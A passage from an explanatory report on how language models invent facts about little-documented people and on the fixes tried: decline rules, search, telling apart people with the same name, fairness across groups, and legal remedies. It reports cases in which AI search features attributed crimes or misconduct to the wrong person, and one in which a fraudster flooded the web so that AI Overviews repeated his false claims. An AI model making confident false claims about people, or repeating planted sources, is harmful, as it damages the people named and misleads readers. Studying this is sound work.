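| Decline if the estimated chance is below 50% | 47% | 39 | 8 |

The lower frequency cut-off is a good first filter because it removes 23 errors and loses only two right answers. Raising the cut-off to 1,000 documents removes another 18 errors but also 17 right answers, because it treats everyone in the middle group alike. The estimate of correctness gives 11 more right answers and four fewer wrong ones than the higher cut-off. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong one loses three, it is also the only rule that scores better than declining every question, which scores zero.

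The figures are invented, but they are close to averages that Ni and colleagues found. The two frequency rules give the right decision for 68 and 69 of the 100 answers, close to the average for the subject's popularity. The estimate gives the right decision for 84, close to the average for their full combination.

### When counts mislead

If Paul Dremmick were called John Smith, a frequency check would find a huge number of mentions and let the model answer. Co-occurrence wouldn't help much with his birthday, because "John Smith" probably appears near every date of the year somewhere in a large corpus. Ni and colleagues had the same problem with the band Queen, whose name has many other uses. They removed films, songs and answers that appeared in more than 6,000 documents, so their results don't show how well the correction handles shared names. A system could first work out which John Smith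 each document refers to, but that is hardest for people who appear in few documents.

A frequency cut-off fails in a different way for famous people. Rui Castanhal is mentioned often enough to pass any cut-off, so the system would answer even a question about his primary school. A co-occurrence check could catch an invented school, but not a real school he once visited that news reports mention beside his name.

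A system might decline to answer a question about Osslund even when the model would be right. A cut-off at 1,000 documents would block every question about her. A co-occurrence check is more lenient, since the one page with her birthday gives a count of one. But if she appears on that page as "H. Osslund", a search for her full name finds nothing and the system withholds a correct date. Coverage differs between groups of people, so the rate of these unnecessary refusals would differ too.

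Outsiders can't count how often a name appears in a closed training corpus, but counts from an open corpus may be a usable substitute. Min and colleagues used counts from the OLMo 2 corpus to decide when GPT-5-chat needed to search. On one question set, the model was 60% accurate with this method, compared with 51% when it searched once before every answer and 47% when it searched after every sentence. This suggests that counts from one corpus can guide a model trained on another. The substitution is riskier for someone documented on only one page, which might be in one corpus but not the other. An index of the corpus also goes out of date, so someone who first attracted attention after it was built would seem undocumented.

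The company that trained a closed model could avoid the substitution by counting names in its own corpus. None of these studies describes a deployed assistant that does this. QuCo-RAG is a research prototype, and Ni and colleagues tested their correction only on stored questions and answers.

### Partial answers and hedges

Refusing a whole question can discard facts the model has right. A system asked for a biography of Osslund could give her field and university but leave out her date of birth. To do this, it needs a reliable estimate of how likely each detail is to be correct.

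*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into units of one or two words, 15% of which were false. Llama 3 8B's token probabilities barely separated the false units from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.57. The best method reached 0.78. It scores only names and other key words, adjusts for how common each word is, and raises a word's uncertainty score when earlier words it depends on were uncertain.

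Even this method is too inaccurate to use for automatic deletion. At the cut-off that best balanced its two kinds of mistake, it caught 66% of the false units, but 62% of the units it flagged were true. The test may understate how well the method can work, because Llama 3 was scoring text that another model had written. Yeh and colleagues also found that errors were more common towards the end of a sentence: 36% of the last six words were false, compared with 9% of the first six. Cutting extra details from the ends of sentences may therefore be a simple way to reduce errors in a biography.

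A system can also give a less precise answer. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and sometimes just to 1998. Their method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Giving only the year would be a better response. A system could do the same if repeated answers about Osslund name different days in the same year, although agreement on the year doesn't guarantee that it is right.

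Hedged wording keeps the doubtful detail but warns the reader. Gottesman and Geva found that models hedged on more questions about an entity when its internal familiarity score was lower, so a system might use such a score to choose its wording. "Probably" is reasonable for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but misleading for a guess at Dremmick's birthday, which is almost certain to be wrong. Leaving the date out is safer, and the system can still say which parts of the question it can answer. There is little evidence that hedging works as a protection, because these studies measured whether scores and hedges track accuracy, not what readers do with a hedged claim about a real person.

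## Does looking a person up prevent fabrication?

Looking a person up prevents many fabrications if a page gives the answer and the system can tell that the page is about the right person. A search that finds nothing useful can make the model's answer worse than if it had answered from memory. A search can also lead the model to combine true facts about different people into one false biography. Most of the detailed measurements come from models released between 2020 and 2024. Current assistants probably read documents better than those models did, but that doesn't help with people like Paul Dremmick if there are no pages about them to read.

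### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question arrives and having the model answer from them. Suppose a user asks for Henrike Osslund's birthday. A typical system goes through five steps, and each can fail:

1. The system decides whether to search. If her name seems familiar enough, the model may answer from memory.
2. It writes a query. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), which teaches small models to search, gives them one pattern for a fact about a known subject ("When is the birthday of Albert Einstein?") and another for finding a subject from a fact ("Who was born in 1879?"). The first pattern may miss Osslund's birthday if the page that gives it calls her "H. Osslund".
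3. It chooses passages from the results. These may be about another Osslund, or come from the conference programme that misprints her birthday as 12 November.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages. It may misread them or fill a gap from memory.
5. It adds citations. A link makes the answer look checked, but the page behind it may not support the claim.

A lawsuit against Google alleges the last of these failures, though the claim is unproven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the author James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement.

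Looking a person up takes several steps, and each one adds a chance of failure. If a search finds the right page 70% of the time, the system matches it to the right Osslund 90% of the time, and the model copies the date correctly 95% of the time, the chance of a sourced and correct answer is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. The other 40% of attempts can produce fabrications unless the system detects the failure and declines to answer.

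### How much searching helps

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA questions, Mallen and colleagues also tested retrieval by giving each model one paragraph from Wikipedia along with the question. With the better of two search methods, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Search helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search tool beat the much larger GPT-3 without search.

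The average gain hides a large loss. Mallen and colleagues report how often GPT-3 was right with and without the paragraph, and how often the paragraph contained the answer. Combining those figures gives approximate results for the two situations:

| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | Right from memory | Right with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
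| Doesn't contain the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

When retrieval returned a useless paragraph, GPT-3's accuracy fell by more than half. Across all questions, retrieval replaced a correct answer from memory with a wrong one 10% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17% of the time. The prompt didn't tell the model it could decline to answer, so these figures don't show whether it could have recognised a useless paragraph.

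In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao and colleagues switched off web search in four models that normally use it. Three then gave fewer fully correct answers, but Perplexity's Sonar-Large gave more. Models with search also lost less accuracy on rare names than models without it, though Cohere's two search models still did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

Search can increase the number of false claims even when it raises the percentage that are true, because models with search tend to write more. Sonar-Small, a search model built on Llama 3 8B, had support for 84% of its claims, compared with 79% for Llama 3 8B. But it made about 45 claims per answer instead of 27, so it made roughly seven unsupported claims per answer instead of six. Perplexity had also trained the model further, so search may not be the only reason for the difference.

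Zhao and colleagues traced 119 unsupported claims by Cohere's models to the pages retrieved. In 52 cases, the pages contained the right text but the model didn't follow it. In 21, web pages contradicted each other, and in only 5, the search returned irrelevant text. Most of the rest were mistakes by the checking software.

When Zhao and colleagues built the test, they removed every name with no usable web page and every name with more than one meaning. They would have excluded Dremmick, who has no usable page, and anyone called John Smith, a name many people share. These exclusions make the search step look far more reliable than it would be for most private people.

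Newer evidence is less specific to people. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of models that can search, and explains why it is hard to be sure that a question requires search. The answer must be missing from the model's training data, which differs between models, and present in the search results. The test therefore uses rare subjects and questions that combine several facts.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave five Qwen3 models web results while they looked for false statements in a text. Search helped them find and correct errors, generally more than step-by-step reasoning did, but the strongest models gained little. Incomplete or poorly matched results limited the benefit. Neither study compares a current assistant's answers about the same little-known people with and without search, so they don't show how much search now reduces fabrication about someone like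 Osslund.

### When no page exists

When a search for Dremmick finds nothing about him, the system's output should state that. The lack of results doesn't show that he doesn't exist, since most people who repair lifts have no web page about them.

A search engine rarely returns an empty list. It may return pages about other people named Dremmick, lift companies, or a darts player named Paul Drummock. The model then has several passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, much like GPT-3 when it was given useless paragraphs. To avoid fabricating, it has to recognize that the passages aren't about the person in the question, and then not answer from memory.

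A model's memory is a poor fallback when a lookup fails. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models behave much the same way with nonexistent concepts as with rare real ones. If that also holds for people, a model relying on memory may describe a sparsely documented person like Dremmick as readily as it describes an invented one.

Having a search tool may also make a model less likely to decline. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the four models with search answered for 97% to nearly 100% of the names, while Claude 3 Haiku, without search, answered for 73%. Every name in the test had web pages, so answering was often reasonable, but answering as readily about someone with no pages would be harmful.

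A model can still fabricate facts when a search returns only partial results. Suppose a search for Osslund's biography finds her university and her field but not where she studied. A model that writes a full biography may add a plausible doctorate between the two sourced facts, and a citation at the end of the paragraph will appear to cover all three. To prevent this, a system can require a supporting passage for each claim and delete any claim without one. This would remove some true facts that the model remembers, but the reader could check everything that remained.

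### When the only page is wrong

Thousands of pages give Rui Castanhal's birthday, so a system can correct a fan site's mistake by going with the majority. For Osslund, one page gives 2 November and one misprinted programme gives 12 November, so counting sources can't settle which is right. The system could report both dates or prefer the page that Osslund probably wrote herself, but if its search returns only the programme, nothing in the results indicates a problem.

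Pages also go out of date. Zhao and colleagues found one source that called the researcher Dongmei Zhang an assistant managing director at Microsoft Research Asia and another that called her a deputy managing director. Both titles may have been correct at different times. Newer pages usually show such a change for a well-known person, but an old staff page may be the only source on a lesser-known academic who has since moved, so a model that copies it accurately can still be wrong.

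The fewer pages there are about a person, the easier it is for someone to control what a search finds. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an Oregon man who, with a partner, allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women, with AI Overviews supporting his claim to be a professional American football player. Prosecutors say he had flooded the web with false claims that Google's AI then repeated as fact (Prada, 2026, *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*). Years of match reports and team pages would have contradicted a false story about a real star.

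Fictional pages can mislead a search without targeting anyone. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and a search engine's AI answers made him think he had missed something major in an investigation. He calls this a feedback loop. A similar loop could form around Osslund if a website published a model's invented account of her career and a later search used it as a source. Her birthday would then have a citation even though the model guessed the date, and a second site that copied the first would look like independent confirmation.

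### True facts about the wrong person

Shared names cause errors that ordinary fact-checking misses. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had models write biographies for 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, the models received five short passages, which covered an average of 2.2 people with that name. Llama 2 13B described Dick Hanley as one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football.

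Checking each claim separately would give that biography a perfect score, because every claim has a Wikipedia page that supports it. To compute their stricter score, Chiang and Lee group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who fits them best, and count only the claims true of that person. If seven of ten claims fit the swimmer and three fit the footballer, the score falls from 100% to 70%.

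Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | Claims true of someone with the name | Claims true of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98% | 92% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 92% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 78% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary accuracy measure but lower on the stricter one, as it copied its sources more faithfully but was worse at keeping apart people who shared a name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. In an automatic version of the test, a larger Llama model did hardly any better than the smaller one. It covered more of the people with the same name but still didn't distinguish them properly.

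A related test shows that models have more trouble telling people apart than reading the documents. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) asked questions such as when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, and supplied documents about everyone the name could refer to. One small model answered that a single senator served from 1829 to 1838 and from 1929 to 1930, combining the terms of Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy.

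Lee and colleagues scored five models from 0 to 1 on how much of each answer they gave together with the right person's name. All five scored 0.70 to 0.80 when they saw one relevant document, but none reached 0.5 when they saw documents about several people or things with the same name. Showing GPT-4 two example answers raised its share of complete answers by about 20 percentage points, to 58%, so instructions can help considerably.

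These models are old, but the tests also make the task easier than on the open web. Wikipedia distinguishes people who share a name with titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", and everyone in Chiang and Lee's test has a page. Conference programmes don't label people this way. If the other Henrike Osslund is a convicted accountant with plenty of press coverage, most results for the name will be about her, and there may be too few pages about the historian to show that they are two people.

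### A documented case in Aachen

A recent German case shows that merging two people still happens. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who left his post as chief physician and professor at a university hospital at the end of June 2026. In August, a colleague alerted him to the results of a search for his name with the German word for release from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to searches, had attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment court cases. The events were real, but they concerned another former university professor. Google declined to act on the doctor's complaints, and a court in Aachen ordered it to stop showing the statements.

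The two men didn't need to share a name for this to happen. In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, Forrester points out that both were university professors who had left their posts, and argues that a system can merge people when enough of their attributes match. He also suggests that the search was about why the doctor had left, which his public record didn't explain. If so, with no page giving the real reason, the system could supply the other man's instead. This is Forrester's interpretation, and a single case can't show how often such merging occurs.

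Forrester mentions another mistake, in which Microsoft's Copilot said a German court reporter had committed crimes that he had covered. Here the pages were about the right man, and his name appeared beside the crimes because he had written the articles, so checking whether the name and the crimes appear together would not catch the error.

### Deciding whether two pages describe one person

Before combining pages, a system can check whether they refer to the same person. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) has language models compare records from sanctions lists. The prompt tells the model to look for contradictions in details such as dates and identity numbers, and to call two records a match if it finds none. One model with 14 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 98.2%, a measure that combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of real matches that the model finds.

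The rule of merging records unless they conflict works when the records have plenty of details to compare. It is risky for sparsely documented people because two short pages seldom contain enough to contradict each other. A programme that lists "H. Osslund, historian" and a court report about "Henrike Osslund, 51" do not conflict, so the rule would merge them.

A safer rule for biographies would require positive evidence that two pages describe the same person, such as the same university and field on both. Chiang and Lee suggest following links, for example from a person's professional profile to a homepage and from there to a list of publications. This rule would exclude some pages that really are about Osslund, but omitting an article does her less harm than attributing someone else's conviction to her.

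Errors may also accumulate as a profile grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) concludes that when language models add records to existing profiles, larger profiles make further false matches easier. The records describe companies that won public contracts in France. If the same is true of people, a model could add the historian's few pages, one after another, to a well-documented accountant's profile. Comparing each new page with a few pages already known to be about the historian, rather than with the whole profile, might limit this.

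### When a system should search

The simplest policy is to search before every answer. This protects Osslund from fabrication by a model that half recognises her name, but useless search results can make a model's answers about famous people worse, as they did with GPT-3. In Min and colleagues' test, even GPT-5-chat did better when the decision to search was based on how often a name appeared in text.

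Mallen and colleagues' alternative, adaptive retrieval, searches only when a subject's Wikipedia page views fall below a cut-off. They set a separate cut-off for each type of question, such as who directed a film, by testing which value gave the most right answers. The best version combined search with a technique in which the model first writes its own background passage. It reached 46.5% accuracy with GPT-3, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Small models gained little because they could answer so few questions without searching that the method searched almost every time.

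Adaptive retrieval searches for obscure subjects just as constant searching does, so it improves on constant searching only for better-known ones. Low popularity is a better reason to search than to refuse, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary search. A rule based on popularity still misjudges common names and obscure facts about famous people.

A third policy is to search when the model is unsure. This needs no popularity data and could trigger a search for obscure facts about Castanhal. However, it would miss the errors that Huang and colleagues found models making with near certainty, and the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues describe, which look like correct recall inside the model.

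For questions about people, it therefore seems best to search if the name is rare or the model is unsure, and otherwise to answer from memory. None of these studies tests that combination on private people. The system would also need to decide after the search whether it found enough to answer. It should give Osslund's birthday only if a passage states it and other details indicate that the passage refers to her. A failed search adds no support for the model's original guess.

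### The privacy cost of looking someone up

A successful search can harm a private person even if every fact it returns is true. Osslund's office hours might be on her staff page, her training route on a running club's site, her street in a parish newsletter and her daughter's name on a school website. Each page has a limited audience and purpose. An assistant that combined them to answer "Tell me about Henrike Osslund" would give a stranger, in seconds, a profile that no single page contains. The effort of compiling it himself might have put him off.

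Errors can increase this exposure, because accurate contact details become more dangerous once a system wrongly ties a person to a controversy. Spot and Web's *Un errore dell’AI attribuisce una campagna alla persona sbagliata* (2026) reports that some AI systems attributed a campaign to a former Converse marketing chief who had left the company before it was released. It links the mistake to the spread of his personal data and to threats.

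Accuracy also conflicts with privacy. A system needs birth dates, employers and family connections to tell two Osslunds apart, so preventing a merged biography may require it to collect more about both women. It can reduce the conflict by using these details to match pages without showing them to the user, and by searching only for the fact in the question. If a user asks about Osslund's publications, for example, the system could use her university and field and ignore the parish newsletter. It may be better not to search at all for where she lives, even though a search might well find the right answer.

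## Which people bear the errors, and which remedies are fair to them?

Fabrication most affects people who are barely documented, and some groups include far more of them than others. Differences in documentation could explain most of the measured gaps between groups. People with common East Asian surnames may fare worse even with as many citations as others, perhaps because models confuse them with namesakes. If a model can answer fewer questions correctly about one group than another, a rule for when to decline to answer can't give both groups the same error rate and the same chance of an answer unless it also withholds correct answers about the better-documented group.

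### Who has little written about them

Gaps in documentation are easiest to count on Wikipedia. WikiProject Women in Red, whose volunteers write missing articles, reports that 20.38% of the English edition's 2.14 million biographies were about women in June 2026, up from 15.53% in October 2014. Wikimedia Norge's *Gender gap* gives an undated figure of 18% for the Norwegian edition.

These shares don't show how likely a particular woman is to have an article. Wikipedia covers centuries in which few women could hold public office or a university chair, so men would have more articles even if editors treated every living person alike. Comparisons within one profession are more informative, but their results differ. Earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were about twice as likely as female ones to have a biography, according to PsyPost's *Female biology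 professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of biology professors in which the trend reversed in 2022, and women are now more likely than men to have one.

Most people have no Wikipedia article, so models depend more on other text for facts about them. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, software tools and other subjects. A model counted as recognising a subject only if it gave a true, specific fact that it couldn't have guessed from the question. On average, 64% of the models recognised a computer science professor in the United States, compared with 33% for one in China and 26% for one in India. Li and Shi did not match these professors by citations, so differences in their published work may explain part of the gap.

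Accomplished people can be obscure too. On average, only 9% of the models recognised a given author of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on that model. The authors' names appear in a long list, and little else has been written about most of them.

None of these document counts can distinguish people whom editors overlooked from people who stay out of the record by choice, although the two groups may want opposite things from a chatbot. Paul Dremmick may be content that no page names him, while Henrike Osslund probably wants readers to find her articles but not her home address.

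### Errors by gender, nationality and language

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had founded certain start-ups and who had won Nobel Prizes and acting Oscars. The table shows how often the models, at their least random setting, gave a wrong name or declined to answer.

| People to name | Model | Women missed | Men missed |
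|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up founders | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 95% |
| | GPT-4 | 61% | 66% |
| Oscar winners | GPT-3.5 | 38% | 29% |
| | GPT-4 | 3% | 2% |
| Nobel laureates | GPT-3.5 | 24% | 35% |
| | GPT-4 | 2% | 4% |

GPT-3.5 did worse on female actors than on male ones, but better on female laureates than on male ones. A difference in prominence could explain this, because the female laureates had on average 260% more search results than the male ones, while the female Oscar winners had 17% fewer. But these are group averages, and Rhue and colleagues did not compare men and women who were equally prominent.

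The results for founders show why misses and fabrications need separate counts. GPT-4 named more of the women correctly, so by accuracy alone it did better on women. But it also invented more names when the founder was a woman, and declined more often when the founder was a man. Both models are now old, and the researchers inferred each founder's gender from a first name.

A model's confidence can also be less reliable for some groups, and an average can hide this. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral 7B when each of about 5,000 people was born, and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, the model's confidence was close to its accuracy. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

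This can happen because errors in different groups cancel out. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answers about two groups of equal size, and is right 80% of the time about one and 40% about the other. Its average accuracy is 60%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Chen and colleagues propose calibrating each group separately. They also found worse calibration for less popular people. But they examined popularity and nationality separately, so differences in popularity could partly explain the gap between nationalities.

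The language of the question may also matter. In *Multi-FAct* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote biographies of national leaders that scored notably higher for factual accuracy in English, Spanish, French, German and Swahili than in the other languages tested. Li and Shi translated questions about 240 subjects into Chinese and found little effect, with no group's recognition rate changing by more than four percentage points. The results are compatible because a model needs only one specific fact to pass Li and Shi's test, but many to write an accurate biography.

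The country in which a question is set can also change the quality of the answer. Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, had models recommend scholars. The lists were less factual when prompts were set in South Africa. Prompts set in Japan produced highly factual lists that leaned towards very productive scholars.

Some comparisons find no large gap. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested three models' recommendations of academic papers and found that the recommended authors' gender, race and nationality did not differ significantly from the real distribution. Zhong and colleagues used software to sort invented authors' surnames into 12 ethnic categories and found a detectable but modest skew. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the names in their collection of papers and 17.3% of the invented ones.

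They measured the overall difference with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they differ as much as possible. V was at most 0.035 when they counted an invented name each time it appeared with a different paper, and about 0.10 when they counted each distinct name once. In the second count, English and other Western names were about 1.5 times as common as expected, and Russian names were about two-thirds as common as expected.

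This test measures which names models invent, but not whose papers lose their real authors. The ethnic distribution would look fair even if a model replaced every Chinese author with an invented Chinese one.

### Less documentation, or worse results at equal documentation?

Models could make more errors about some groups because they have less text about those groups, or because they learn less from the same amount of text. Adding text would close the gap in the first case but might not in the second.

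*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), an earlier study by Li, provides the best evidence that models recognise some groups of people less often than others who are equally well documented. Li asked 140 models about 345 researchers. With citations held constant, the models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for researchers with unique names.

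However, the citation counts may be too high for researchers who share a name. Li looked closely at 20 researchers and found that most of those who were highly cited but rarely recognised by models had been credited with a namesake's citations. If this mistake is common in the full sample, researchers with shared names look better documented than they are, and the comparison exaggerates their disadvantage.

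Sharing a name could also put people at a real disadvantage. If twenty researchers are called Wei Zhang, a model has to work out which one each document describes. Databases have a similar problem. In *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015), people with Asian surnames were 17% of the authors in a set of biology papers, but 62% to 69% of those misidentified when software told people apart by surname and initials. On this account, the disadvantage comes from the shared name rather than ethnicity as such, so it would also affect someone called John Smith.

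The evidence on gender is weaker. Among computer science professors whose first names software could classify, Li and Shi found that models recognised men 8.5 percentage points more often than women. The gaps in two smaller groups of researchers were 2.5 and 5.5 points, and either could be due to chance. Li and Shi did not compare men and women with similar citation counts, so the men may have had more written about them.

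Even people with identical citation counts may not be equally documented. In Li's earlier study, models recognised programming-language researchers 44% of the time and computer-architecture researchers 18% of the time, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations on average. Li and Shi also found that models recognised professors at MIT and Berkeley more often than professors with similar citation counts at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. They attribute such gaps to blogs, tutorials and podcasts, which spread names without adding citations. To show that results differ between equally documented people, researchers would have to match people by how much training text is identifiably about them.

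A model that recognises fewer people from one group than from another will fabricate more about that group only if it answers when it doesn't recognise a name. Some of Li and Shi's models often replied "unknown" in such cases, while others always produced a confident biography.

### Measured errors and argued harms

These studies measure models' errors, but most of what they imply about harm rests on argument. In *Factual or Contextual?* (2023), Goyal, Nenkova and Daumé trained small models to describe people mentioned in news articles. The models tended to choose true descriptions of familiar people that didn't suit the article, but with unfamiliar people they more often chose false descriptions that did suit it. In one example, a model described Thomas Bach, then president of the International Olympic Committee, as chairman of the Russian Olympic Committee in a sentence about the Winter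 Olympics in Sochi.

Goyal and colleagues argue that readers are least likely to notice a false description of someone they don't know. This is plausible, and it would make errors about Osslund more harmful than errors about Rui Castanhal. But they measured the models' errors and people's familiarity with names, not how often readers believed the false descriptions.

Individual cases, such as that of the doctor in Aachen, show that a false claim can do serious damage, but not how often this happens or whether some groups suffer more. Claims about the harm of a chatbot's silence also rest mostly on argument. Osslund might miss a conference invitation because a chatbot declined to describe her work, but probably nobody would record the loss.

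### One cut-off applied to two groups

A rule that ignores group membership can still affect groups very differently. Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 people in a well-documented group and 100 in a thinly documented one. Its accuracy depends only on how many documents name the person, so it treats equally documented people alike.

| Documents that name the person | Accuracy | People in the well-documented group | People in the thinly documented group |
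|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 90% | 60 | 10 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Fewer than 10 | 10% | 20 | 70 |

The developer can have the model answer everything, or set a cut-off below which it declines:

| Rule | Group | Answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | Well documented | 100 | 66 | 34 | 34% |
| | Thinly documented | 100 | 26 | 74 | 74% |
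| Answer at 10 documents or more | Well documented | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| | Thinly documented | 30 | 19 | 11 | 37% |
| Answer above 1,000 documents | Well documented | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| | Thinly documented | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |

The strictest rule makes answers about the two groups equally reliable. It prevents 73 false answers about the thinly documented group, compared with 28 about the well-documented group. But it also gives no answer about 90 of the thinly documented people, and it removes 17 of the 26 right answers about that group, compared with 12 of 66 about the well-documented group.

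Better decisions about when to decline would help, but they wouldn't remove the gap. Even a system that declined only when its answer would be wrong would answer 66 questions about one group and 26 about the other. Narrowing the gap requires giving the model more information. If search raised accuracy for people with fewer than ten documents from 10% to 60%, the number of right answers would rise to 76 for the first group and 61 for the second, but search can't do this for people like Dremmick.

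### Equal errors, equal coverage or priority for private people

One standard of fairness requires equal error rates. The case for it is that a reader could trust an answer about anyone to the same degree, and no group would have a larger share of false answers. Rhue and colleagues use a common measure of this kind, the demographic parity difference:

difference = |rate for one group − rate for the other|

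If the difference in miss rates between women and men is zero, the model treats the groups equally, but both rates may still be high. For founders, the difference was 1 percentage point for GPT-3.5 and 5 points for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 looks fairer only because it missed almost everyone. GPT-4 had lower miss rates for both women and men.

Equal error rates can also hide differences in how often a model declines to answer for different groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured this in a different task, guessing the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89% of those labels were correct. A program built for the task was correct for 90% of the same voters, so much of Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping difficult names.

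The half of voters Haiku labeled "Unknown" included a disproportionate number of older Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and a researcher who relied on Haiku's labels would overstate that gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues thus measured how uneven omissions distort research statistics, but not how they affect the voters themselves.

Equal coverage would require the system to answer as often about one group as about the other. Its supporters can argue that people increasingly meet scholars, professionals and job candidates through chatbots, so declining to answer about an overlooked group makes its members harder to find. The objection is that an answer is worth having only if it is likely to be right. To answer 60 questions about each group in the example, the system would have to answer about 30 people in the thinly documented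 group who have fewer than ten documents each. It would then give 38 wrong answers about that group and 6 about the other. It could instead cut coverage of the well-documented group to 10%, but that would withhold 45 right answers without helping anyone in the thinly documented group.

A third standard puts preventing harm to private people first. A false claim about Dremmick may be the only thing a reader finds, while thousands of pages could contradict one about Castanhal. Developers could therefore require a model to be more confident before it answers when an error would do more damage. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, for example, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 3 points to 19 would raise the required confidence from 75% to 95%.

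Deciding who counts as private is difficult. A landlord or local official may appear in few documents but have considerable power over others, and a rule based on obscurity would shield them from legitimate questions. It would also keep the system from discussing scholars whom encyclopedias have overlooked and who would like more attention.

Setting the threshold by the claim as well as the person avoids part of this problem. A system could name Osslund's university at 75% confidence but require far stronger evidence, including a source, before linking her to a crime. For damaging claims, this seems the most defensible of these policies, because a false accusation usually harms her more than a missing answer harms the reader. For harmless professional facts, coverage deserves more weight. For both kinds of claim, developers would need to publish error rates and coverage for each group, since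 neither figure can be inferred from the other.

### More data about a person, or less?

Training a model on more text about Osslund might reduce fabrication, but it would also make true details about her easier to extract. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely represented people together, which limits their ability to reconstruct details unique to one person. This limitation leads a model to invent Osslund's birthday, but it may also protect her privacy by keeping the model from revealing the real date.

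She could also give up some privacy and gain almost no accuracy. Li and Shi compared models trained on data from before and after the GPT-5 system card came out. The models that could have seen it recognised its authors no more often than the earlier ones (4% against 5%). Publication alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will know a person, though a detailed biography might do more than a list of names, which contains few facts to learn.

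Teaching a model to decline to answer is less intrusive than teaching it everyone's details. Refusal training can use a sample of unfamiliar names and carry over to others, so developers don't have to collect Dremmick's birthday to stop a model from inventing it. The choice is harder for Osslund, because readers have good reason to want accurate answers about her work. Developers could include her publications and university but leave out her family and address, though it would be difficult to separate these reliably across a whole corpus.

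Filtering out personal details can introduce another inequality. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as Albanir and Albania. The models detected these names 20% to 40% less often than common American first names. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names and sentences, so the gap in ordinary text is probably smaller, but a privacy filter with this weakness would still protect people with such names less well.

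Removing a person's data doesn't prevent fabrication, and the person may not know that a model has invented facts about them. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) observe that users know little about what models link to their names. The researchers built a tool that lets people check.

Fame probably makes errors easier to correct, though this too is argued rather than measured. Castanhal's agent can issue a statement that hundreds of newspapers repeat. Osslund can correct only her staff page, and a model may never learn from it. Dremmick has no page to correct, and to prove an invented birthday wrong he would have to publish his real one.

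## What can a person do when a model invents facts about them?

A person can ask the company to correct or remove a false claim, complain to a data protection authority, or go to court. The fastest known result was an injunction against Google, which a German doctor obtained within four weeks of learning about the claims. American defamation suits have been slower, and none of those described here has yet led to damages. A data protection complaint from a Norwegian private citizen was still pending after twenty months.

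The person needs evidence whichever route they take. AI answers change from one query to the next, so Pfitzer advises taking a screenshot that shows the search terms, date and time.

### Who has complained so far

Most of the claimants already had a public profile, or were companies:

| Claimant | Profile before the dispute | Against | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
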